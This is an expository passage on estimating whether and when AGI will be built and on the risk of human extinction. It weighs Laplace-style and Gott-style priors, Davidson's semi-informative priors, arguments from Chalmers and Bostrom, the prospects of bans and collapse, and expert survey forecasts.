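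Because of the virtual success, the formula gives an event that has not happened in T years the same chance as one that last happened exactly T years ago, if that date is all we know. Sevilla and Erdil apply it to large earthquakes in Chile, and estimate a 52% chance of another within seven and a half years when the last was seven years ago. Likewise, applying the formula to AGI with a clock that starts in 1956 gives the same chance as if somebody had built AGI that year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula gives too high a chance when the record is short and we have other reasons to expect a long wait.

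### Two clocks for extinction

For human extinction, the same formula gives very different answers depending on when the record starts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. With T at 300,000, the chance of extinction in the next century is 100/300,100, or 0.03%. If we start the clock in 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, T is 81 and the chance is 100/181, or 55%. The change of start date alone makes the second figure more than 1,600 times the first.

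Choosing a clock means judging which past years resemble the coming ones. The long clock assumes that a century with nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI is like the three thousand before it. The short clock excludes everything before 1945, which is reasonable if the danger comes from modern technology, but the remaining record is so short that the virtual success dominates the result. A clock that started only four years ago, for a danger from recent AI, would put the chance of extinction within a century at 96%. This rule gives newer dangers a higher probability simply because people have had less time to survive them.

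The choice of start year also matters for AGI, but much less. The estimated chance of AGI within 30 years is 27% if the count starts in 1945, the year of the first digital computer, and twice as high, 54%, if it starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable.

### Gott's argument from age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates or imaginary successes. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his trip, so he had an even chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. If a quarter of its life had passed, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters had passed, it had two years and eight months. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for a further period between those two figures.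 It came down twenty years later, within his range.

He called this the "delta t" argument. If our moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's total duration, there is a 1/(1 + Y) chance that its future will be at least Y times as long as its past. With Y equal to t/T, this is T/(T + t) again. In 1993 Gott applied it in *Nature* to the human species, whose age he took to be 200,000 years, and concluded with 95% confidence that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. (The better-known doomsday argument, which counts people instead of years, is a different one.)

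*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, by the physicist Carlton Caves (2000), showed that the argument does not remove the need for a prior. About half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, so a dog of unknown age has about an even chance of being in its first half. But a twelve-year-old dog does not have an even chance of reaching 24. Once we know a dog's age, we should take our prior beliefs about how long dogs live, rule out the lifespans shorter than that age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. The fact that we looked at a random moment then has no further effect.

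Caves also found a subtler mistake in the Bayesian version of the argument that Gott endorsed. A random moment would most likely fall before the thing began or after it ended, so finding it in progress is evidence that it lasts a long time, and the argument leaves this evidence out. When Caves corrected this, Gott's formula followed only from a prior in which the probability of a total duration is inversely proportional to its square and no time scale stands out. But a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday has an obvious time scale, the human lifespan, and Gott's formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150.

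To test how far Gott believed his formula, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs from people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not reach twice its age. Under his own rule, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall, but he declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the list. A second paper with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), reports that all six dogs had died and Gott would have lost every bet.

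Monton and Kierland defend Gott in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They consider it unfair to treat his formula as a universal law, because Gott said that information about how long such things last should override it. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been shooting for ten minutes and one that has been shooting for years. It would be more surprising to see the second stop during the visit, so a geyser's age is some evidence of how much longer it will last. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that biologists without data on species should collect some. Monton and Kierland answer that data are sometimes out of reach, and that a person may still need an estimate in the meantime.

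The geyser example is convincing, but it doesn't help much with estimates about humanity. Caves also accepts the formula where no time scales can be found, so the practical disagreement is over how often people know that little. We know a good deal about what kills species and what a nuclear war might do, and even more about how AI develops.

Another objection applies even when we know nothing else about the thing in question. *Against the Copernicans* (Weatherson 2007) considers two plays, one of which opened before the other. They have been running together for exactly as long as the newer play has been running, so the formula gives "both are still running" and "the newer one is still running" the same probability at every future date. This implies that if the newer play is still running, the older one is certain to be running too, which nobody would believe about two unrelated plays. The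 formula therefore can't apply to everything with a known age, and we have to choose where to apply it, just as we have to choose between 1945 and the origin of the species.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but replaced its arbitrary parts with judgments that people can inspect. His 2021 report defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should believe if they went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the resources going into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it draws on the history of other technologies but leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI.

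His main complaint about Laplace's rule is its 50% chance of success on the first trial. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and a prior that is far too hopeful in 1956 is still too hopeful decades later. From 2020, plain Laplace gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability of 1/N, to be estimated from other cases. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

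1/(N + n/v)

where v is the number of virtual successes. This number controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success the yearly chance falls to 1/150, with a tenth of one it falls to 1/600, and with ten it hardly moves, to 1/105. He thinks the second change is too large and the third too small, and prefers values between a half and one.

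To choose the first-trial probability, he used four reference classes:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
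| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class is based on eleven successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years. His cautious estimate tries to correct for the failed projects this list leaves out. The second is a check on the whole method, which would predict an implausible number of revolutions each decade if it gave every technology under development a high chance. The third assumes two such transformations in history. The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and described all four arguments as fairly weak.

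The start date then matters less than it did under the simpler formula, because when the first-trial probability is low, each failure lowers the estimate less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and yearly trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.8% from a 2000 start, 4.2% from 1956 and 2.3% from 1650. A start in 5000 BC would cut it to 0.22% if every year counted equally. When Davidson weighted the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance rose to about 3%.

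The type of trial matters more. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% rise in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, or a 1% rise in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Research effort and computing power were both growing fast, so using either one gives many more trials in the years before 2036. The central estimate rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. The estimate also rises in Ord's mathematics if the unknown hazard grows in proportion to the time since 1956. We then square T/(T + t), which raises the chance of AGI within 30 years from 30% to 51%.

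Averaging over these versions, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible, Davidson arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high settings gave 1% and 18% for the earlier date and 5% and 35% for the later one. If we carry his calendar-year rule forward to 2026, with one virtual success and no weight on impossibility, it compares with the simpler formula as follows:

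| Prior, after 70 years without AGI | AGI within 30 years | AGI within 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| T/(T + t) | 30% | 50% |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 15% | 29% |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 8% | 16% |
| First-trial probability 1/1,000 | 3% | 6% |

### How much a prior can settle

Priors like these protect against concluding from decades of failure that AGI has almost no chance of arriving soon. In Davidson's central case, the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 lower its yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so anyone whose estimate is much lower must have expected before research began that AGI would take many centuries. These priors also protect against near-certainty that AGI will arrive within a few years when the only evidence is that people are trying hard.

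These priors cannot be used to estimate whether AGI will ever arrive. Every version with a virtual success gives AGI an eventual probability of 100% if the trials continue forever, however low the first-trial probability. Davidson recognised this, and his estimate stays below 100% only because he gave some weight to AGI being impossible. If each calendar year is a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, an initial weight of 10% on impossibility grows to 12% by 2020, because the failures so far are slightly more likely if AGI is impossible. The eventual probability of AGI is then 88%. This figure depends almost entirely on the initial 10%, which was chosen by intuition, and it doesn't allow for a ban or a collapse that stops the trials.

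Evidence about AI itself has also left little use for a prior built on the completion times of eleven other technologies. Moving from an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to an 80% chance takes evidence that is 46 times likelier if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. A single benchmark result is unlikely to be that strong, but by late 2026 informed people were arguing about whether existing systems already qualified as AGI. An afternoon of reading the news that year would have been enough to justify the update.

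For extinction, nothing comparable has replaced the prior. If we use the same method, with yearly trials starting in 1945 and one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 36% chance of extinction in the next century, 1/1,000 gives 8.5%, and 1/10,000 gives 1%. The 81 years of survival since 1945 hardly affect the two lower estimates. With 1/1,000, they reduce the chance for a century only from 9.1% to 8.5%, so the estimate still depends almost entirely on the starting probability.

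## Whether a surviving humanity could fail to build AGI

Whether humanity ever builds AGI depends on whether it is possible and whether people permanently stop trying. Arguments about brains, computation and politics are relevant to both questions.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) sets out the case for eventual AGI in numbered premises, beginning with "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)". By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, or motivational, such as people not wanting to build AI or preventing others from building it.

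Chalmers's AI matches an average human, who can't do all the intellectual work that humans can, so it falls short of AGI. To close this gap, he adds the premise that people will soon improve on whatever method first produces human-level AI. Choosing whom to emulate would also help, since emulations of a leading chemist, a judge and a novelist could together do the work of all three.

### Emulation and evolution

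His main argument for the premise has three steps:

1. The brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. Within centuries, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves.
3. Such an emulation would be AI.

If all three are true, there will be AI within centuries unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers supports the claim about the brain by pointing out that every other organ appears to be a machine. He thinks emulation will become possible because people can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and biologists keep getting better at simulating living systems.

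In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for good simulations of individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the commentaries, one commentator, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. That would be a serious objection if intelligence depended on the details a simulation missed. The milder objection that brains are very complex only implies that simulating them would take longer.

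Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. But our own existence doesn't show how easily intelligence evolves, because we would have to live on a planet where it did, whether that happens on most habitable planets or on one in a trillion. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who raised this problem, thought that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses was some evidence that it isn't extraordinarily hard. Chalmers largely agreed, but he made the evolutionary argument secondary and kept emulation as his primary one.

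Neither argument depends on the methods AI companies use. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at over one half. He listed machine learning as one of several possible routes. Machine learning has since advanced so far that informed people disagree about whether AGI already exists. The emulation argument now matters mainly because it gives a reason to expect AGI eventually even if machine learning stalls.

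### How much the provisos give away

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) defends the more general claim that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. Funding and accident may affect the order of discovery, but Bostrom expects general progress to make even a neglected technology easy enough to complete with very little effort.

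Bostrom says the conjecture that people will succeed unless they stop trying is "not tautological", though it sounds close to trivial. He gives two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues.

Bostrom's proviso that development does not cease may make his claim trivial, depending on what counts as ceasing. If governments outlawed AGI permanently while medicine, physics and the rest of engineering carried on, development would not have ceased in his sense, so the conjecture implies that somebody would still gain the ability to build AGI. This is a bold prediction about politics. If the ban itself counts as development ceasing, the conjecture is much more likely to be true, but it no longer helps us estimate whether AGI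 will arrive.

Chalmers's proviso is the safer kind because his defeaters include bans and lack of interest. If people turned out to be too limited ever to build AI, that would refute his premise and would not count as a defeater. His argument is therefore about ability, and the probability of a defeater has to be argued separately.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the conjecture can't be true of every machine, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while matter and time are finite. He reads it as a claim about what an advanced civilisation could do if some person or group wanted to. His examples include Charles Babbage's programmable calculator, conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. Engineers could probably have built it with the precision available in Babbage's day, so people lacked the will to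 build it for most of that time. But the example is selected, because a list of old ideas that people eventually carried out leaves out those they never did.

Bostrom adds that having a capability does not mean using it. A society could therefore satisfy the conjecture by knowing how to build AGI, even if it never built it.

### Impossibility in principle

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match a human mind. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Lucas thought a human could see that such a statement was true, but a machine could not. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued that human thought relies on physical processes, probably quantum ones, that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic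 rules.

Chalmers thinks these arguments fail and would not rule out AGI even if they succeeded, because AGI need not be an ordinary computer program. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical system, so if it uses special quantum processes, engineers could try to build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus's objection does not apply to systems without symbolic rules. Chalmers gives the example of connectionist processes, the kind found in neural networks. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, so the objection applies mainly to an approach the field has largely abandoned.

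John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. The same answer works here, since AGI is defined by the work a system can do, not by whether it understands or feels anything.

The objection Chalmers takes most seriously comes from a strong form of dualism, in which something nonphysical helps to control human behaviour. If nobody can emulate it or create it artificially, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one, though he does not consider the matter settled.

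An argument that AGI is impossible also has to cover every method of building it, because engineers can accept a limit on one approach and switch to another. *Back to Evolutionary Intelligence* (2024) responds to the case for fundamental limits in Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. It discusses why attempts based on formal logic and algorithmic models failed, then proposes hybrid evolving systems as a way forward. Human brains already have general intelligence, so a proof of impossibility would have to explain why nothing artificial could do what they do.

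### Possible in principle but too hard

Some problems have solutions that no feasible amount of computation can find. In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argued that creating human-level AI by learning from data is such a problem. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under idealised conditions. She can sample as she likes from a distribution of human behaviour, where each sample pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She needs to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that does at least slightly better than chance:

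Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in s. The fraction is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random, and ε is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. The method may fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success does not shrink too quickly either.

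The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem known to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some short program predicts every label or no short program predicts them appreciably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the result on new ones. Success would show that such a program existed, and repeated failure would show that it didn't. Since no efficient method can solve this problem, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that none can solve Ingenia's.

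Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Human behaviour is far more orderly than an arbitrary distribution of this kind. For example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules. Guerzhoy also replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same steps would then prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, although machines have done so since 2012. They would also prove that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

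Treating the hardest cases of a problem as typical is a mistake. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the right weights for a network with only two hidden units and one output unit is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this does not make every practical case hard, but that suitable weights can exist without any guarantee that training will find them.

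Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. He accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases for AGI, meaning the assumptions that make a learning method good at some problems and bad at others. Nobody has ruled this out, but it is less worrying for two reasons. Emulation would copy the structure of a brain, without having to infer human thinking from behaviour. And by September 2026, systems trained largely on human data could solve nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, though they scored much lower on realistic office work. Any intractable part of AGI must lie in what these systems still can't do.

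### Bans that would have to last forever

Most proposals to restrict AI would delay AGI rather than rule it out. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people could develop it safely. Because the prohibition would apply to superintelligence, a signatory could consistently support building AGI that only matched humans. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed cap on existential risk, a company that made its systems safe enough could keep developing them.

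Past bans give some idea of what a stricter one would face. Sandberg's review concludes that "None of the bans have been watertight," but finds that bans tend to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, if few people want it, or if a single authority decides. Bans on human reproductive cloning have probably held because demand is so low. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy and send abroad. Canada banned margarine in 1886, mostly under pressure from the dairy industry, and lifted the ban in 1949.

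AGI has features of both groups. The largest training runs need data centres that inspectors could find, so a ban would be easier to enforce at first. But demand is enormous, several governments and many companies would have to agree, and the software is as portable as encryption. Better chips and algorithms would also shrink the facilities needed, so a ban that was enforceable for the first decade might no longer be enforceable after 90 years.

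A permanent ban would also have to meet four conditions that Bostrom describes for any decision to give up technological progress: enough people must want to stop, every country and underground group must comply, the policy must last for tens of thousands of years or longer, and whatever enforces it must not itself transform the human condition. Awret describes Ben Goertzel's proposal for an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers that could delay an explosion of machine intelligence or forestall it forever. The proposal shows how hard the last condition is to meet, because the AI Nanny might well prevent superintelligence but would itself be AGI.

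As with survival, a ban can last forever only if its yearly chance of ending falls towards zero fast enough. At a constant 1% a year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. If the yearly chance started at 1% and shrank by 2% every year, the ban would have a 61% chance of never ending. The yearly chance might fall like this if building AGI became taboo, or if a very stable world government used surveillance and AI weaker than AGI to keep itself in power. Bostrom considers such a government one of the more durable ways for technology to stop advancing, although he thinks any such plateau is relatively unlikely.

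Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Their reasoning explains why one country might refuse to stop alone. It applies less to a treaty that all the leading countries could verify, and much less to a world under a single government.

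### Collapse and stagnation

A nuclear war or pandemic could destroy civilisation without killing everyone. For this to rule out AGI, the survivors' descendants would have to remain unable to rebuild for as long as humanity lasted. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would do this. His judgment is only modest evidence, because there is no record of recovery from a global collapse. Past collapses were all local, and other advanced societies carried on. The survivors might lack the easily mined coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution, but they would inherit books, tools and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible.

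Civilisation might instead collapse and recover repeatedly. If each recovery had a 10% chance of reaching AGI, the chance of failing twenty times in a row would be about 12%, and it would keep falling with further attempts. Bostrom observes that endless cycles would need a cause that brings down every advanced society without ever killing everyone. Repeated collapse is more likely to end in AGI or extinction than to go on forever.

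Technological progress could stagnate even without a disaster. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a possible world in which obstacles to innovation multiply faster than the ideas for overcoming them. It cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If so, research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep progress constant, which amounts to about a 200-fold increase in a century.

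If effort stayed constant while productivity kept halving on that schedule, all future progress would add up to only about 19 years at today's pace. People would then reach AGI only if it were already close. But productivity presumably falls because researchers have already made the easier discoveries, not simply because time passes, so it should fall more slowly if discoveries slow down. In a simple model where each advance makes the next one proportionally harder, constant effort still produces unlimited progress, but at an ever slower pace. Effort could also grow without more people if AI did some of the research.

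Stagnation would therefore be permanent only if research effort declined for good or the remaining problem contained a barrier that small advances can't overcome. Bostrom gives the example of an extremely complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts engineers cannot test separately. He thinks such barriers are unlikely to block every technology that could transform the human condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology. His argument is weaker for AGI, because the barriers would only have to block the routes to AGI, although these include both machine learning and emulation.

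### Inevitability as a choice

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, object to calling AGI inevitable. They trace the idea through a long series of writers who extended a trend and treated it as a law of history. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, who expects growth to level off in S-shaped curves, fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected use to stabilise at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

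Fisher and Severini also argue that believing AGI is inevitable makes it more likely, because companies and governments that expect somebody to build it want to be first, so they invest and compete. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. People who recognised how uncertain the prediction is would be freer to decide differently.

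This is a good objection to treating AGI as certain, so estimates of the chance of a lasting halt should account for the choices open to politicians and companies. But it does not show that AGI is unlikely, because a race driven by a mistaken belief can still produce AGI, and competition would stop permanently only if almost everyone gave it up and nobody could later change their mind.

Fisher and Severini say that anyone who expects AGI soon must believe that nonbiological intelligence is feasible, that history will continue in much the same way, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Of these, only feasibility is necessary for AGI to arrive eventually. Slow or irregular progress would be enough if it never stopped for good, so a person can reject every exponential forecast and still consider AGI very likely.

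### An illustrative estimate

We can turn these arguments into a number by giving each way of failing a low, a central and a high probability. The probabilities below are illustrative judgments. Each applies only if extinction does not come first and none of the failures in the rows above it has occurred. If AGI is impossible or too hard, we assume that people eventually give up, so the outcome is a lasting halt.

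| Why people never build AGI | Low | Central | High | Effect on the chance of AGI of moving from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 2 points |
| Possible but too hard | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Permanent ban or choice | 1% | 5% | 15% | 13 points |
| Collapse without recovery | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 3 points |
| Lasting stagnation | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |

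AGI arrives only if none of these failures occurs, so we multiply the chances of avoiding each one. With the central values, the result is

0.995 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.90

The chance of AGI, if humanity does not go extinct first, is then about 90%. It is 98% if every input is at its low value and 73% if every input is at its high value. The last column of the table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their central values.

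The result depends most on the chance of a permanent ban on AGI or a permanent choice not to build it. Raising that chance to 40% while keeping the other central values would give a result of 57%. Raising the chance that AGI is impossible to 40% instead would give 54%, but this is much harder to defend, because one would have to explain why nothing artificial could do what brains do. A high chance of a permanent ban requires only a forecast about politics over a very long time, and nobody has a good method for making one. The central value of 5% is already substantial. At the yearly AGI rate of 3% used earlier, it implies roughly a 1 in 600 chance each year that a permanent ban begins.

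A longer wait for AGI gives every kind of halt more time to begin, and multiplying the rows also hides this connection between them. Suppose we knew that AGI was possible and not too hard. If it were only decades away, the low values for a ban, collapse and stagnation might be reasonable, and the chance of AGI would be 98%. If it were many centuries away, the high values might be better, and the chance would be 78%. Our estimate of whether AGI will ever arrive should therefore depend partly on evidence about when it could.

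## What forecasters said about AGI and how they did

The chance that a surviving humanity ever builds AGI depends partly on how long it will take, and most estimates of that time come from asking people. Some surveys of AI researchers also include a survival condition, because respondents are told to assume that nothing terrible happens in the meantime.

### Surveys that assume survival

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. The questionnaire went to 549 people, including participants in conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association and 100 of the field's most cited authors, and 170 replied. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can work in most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. This is a lower bar than AGI. The median respondent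 gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

Respondents had to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". In an earlier poll by Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011, 35 conference participants had to assume only that "no global catastrophe halts progress". Both conditions exclude much more than extinction. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would surely count as a major disruption, and a worldwide ban on AI research might too.

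To convert such a forecast into the chance of AGI given that extinction does not come first, we have to put back the futures in which something disrupts science but people survive. Among the futures without early extinction,

P(AGI) = P(no disruption) × P(AGI, given no disruption) + P(disruption) × P(AGI, given disruption)

Suppose a major disruption has a 20% chance, and humanity eventually builds AGI in 95% of futures without one and 80% of futures with one. The overall chance of AGI is then 92%, three points below the survey-style figure that assumes no disruption, because most disruptions would delay AGI without preventing it. The difference is larger for forecasts with a specific date. If AGI has a 50% chance by 2050 without a disruption and almost no chance with one, its overall chance by 2050 is about 40%.

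Müller and Bostrom also let people answer "never" instead of choosing a year. For the 10% mark, 1.2% did so, as did 4.1% for the 50% mark and 16.5% for the 90% mark. Someone who answers "never" at the 90% mark thinks the chance that such AI will ever exist is below 90%. At least 83.5% of respondents therefore put the eventual chance between 90% and 100%, another 12.4% put it between 50% and 90%, 2.9% put it between 10% and 50%, and 1.2% put it below 10%. The group's average must then lie between 82% and 96%.

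The central values in the illustrative estimate of a lasting halt give a 91% chance of AGI if we leave out collapse, which the survey's condition excludes, and 96% if we leave out bans as well. The two methods agree reasonably well, though respondents did not answer the survey very carefully. Almost 18% of them said that no research method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, yet only two ticked "never" for a 10% chance of it. Most of the 18% must have skipped the question about dates or contradicted themselves.

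The share of people who say "never" also depends on what they think the machine has to do. Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 41% of 123 people said machines would never simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Only 14% there said scientists would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. "Every other aspect" may have made people think of emotion or consciousness, which have nothing to do with whether a machine can do intellectual work.

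### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of this kind in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. They asked most respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

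The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. The two answers should have been close, because occupations consist of tasks.

Only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science, so perhaps those asked about occupations were allowing for wars and collapses. The raw answers published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) make this unlikely. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for all tasks and 12.3% for all occupations. If both questions describe the same event, the condition can explain the whole difference only if respondents thought the chance of avoiding a major disruption for 20 years was at most 12.3/34.7, or 35%. They would then have to believe that a major disruption to science by 2043 was at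 least about 65% likely, and few people who believed that would keep publishing papers on neural networks as usual.

A more likely explanation is that the questions made respondents think of different things. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress. Small changes in format also matter. People who chose a year for a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks had a combined forecast of 17 years, while people who chose probabilities for set years had a combined forecast of 34.

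The published curves can't be used to estimate whether AGI will ever arrive. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to them. Its cumulative probability always climbs to 100%, so the fitted curve treats every respondent as certain that the milestone will eventually be reached. The researchers replaced answers of "never" with 100 million years. Adamczewski found that the fit could also contradict respondents' answers about particular dates. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

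The raw averages limit how many people could have answered "never". A single answer of 100 million years raises an average enormously, and the average answer for when AI would have a 90% chance of doing all tasks was about 457,000 years away, so at most 1 in 200 people can have typed "never" for that question. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 1 in 6 ticked the "never" box. Ten years of progress may have changed some minds, but ticking a box is also easier than typing "never" into a field that asks for a number.

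Adamczewski pooled the two questions with equal weight and took the median respondent at each date, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling is reasonable if the two wordings describe one event, but the result averages two inconsistent sets of answers, and nobody knows which set is closer to the truth. Six of the seven academic articles he found that quoted either result gave only the one for tasks, which has the earlier date.

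### Dates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel answers new questions every few weeks, which makes its forecasts easier to check than those from a one-time survey about the distant future. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

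LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026) reports a median date of 2050 in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the 'AGI 2027' forecast?"). Grace and colleagues reported 2047 for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. LEAP's date is three years later, even though its test is easier and its panel had seen about two and a half more years of rapid progress. The two groups used different methods, so we can't tell how much of the gap is disagreement about AI.

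LEAP's panel also gave substantial weight to much earlier dates. *Introducing LEAP* reported that in the panel's first survey, the average expert put a 23% chance on a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A reader who checked the full results objected that this summary misreported them. A 23% chance by 2030 and an even chance by 2050 are compatible if forecasters expect AGI either soon, while current methods are still improving quickly, or after a much longer wait.

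Other methods give earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. Forecasts had moved earlier under every method and definition they examined. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. The methods are less independent than they look, though, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all follow the same news about AI, and one surprising release can move all three.

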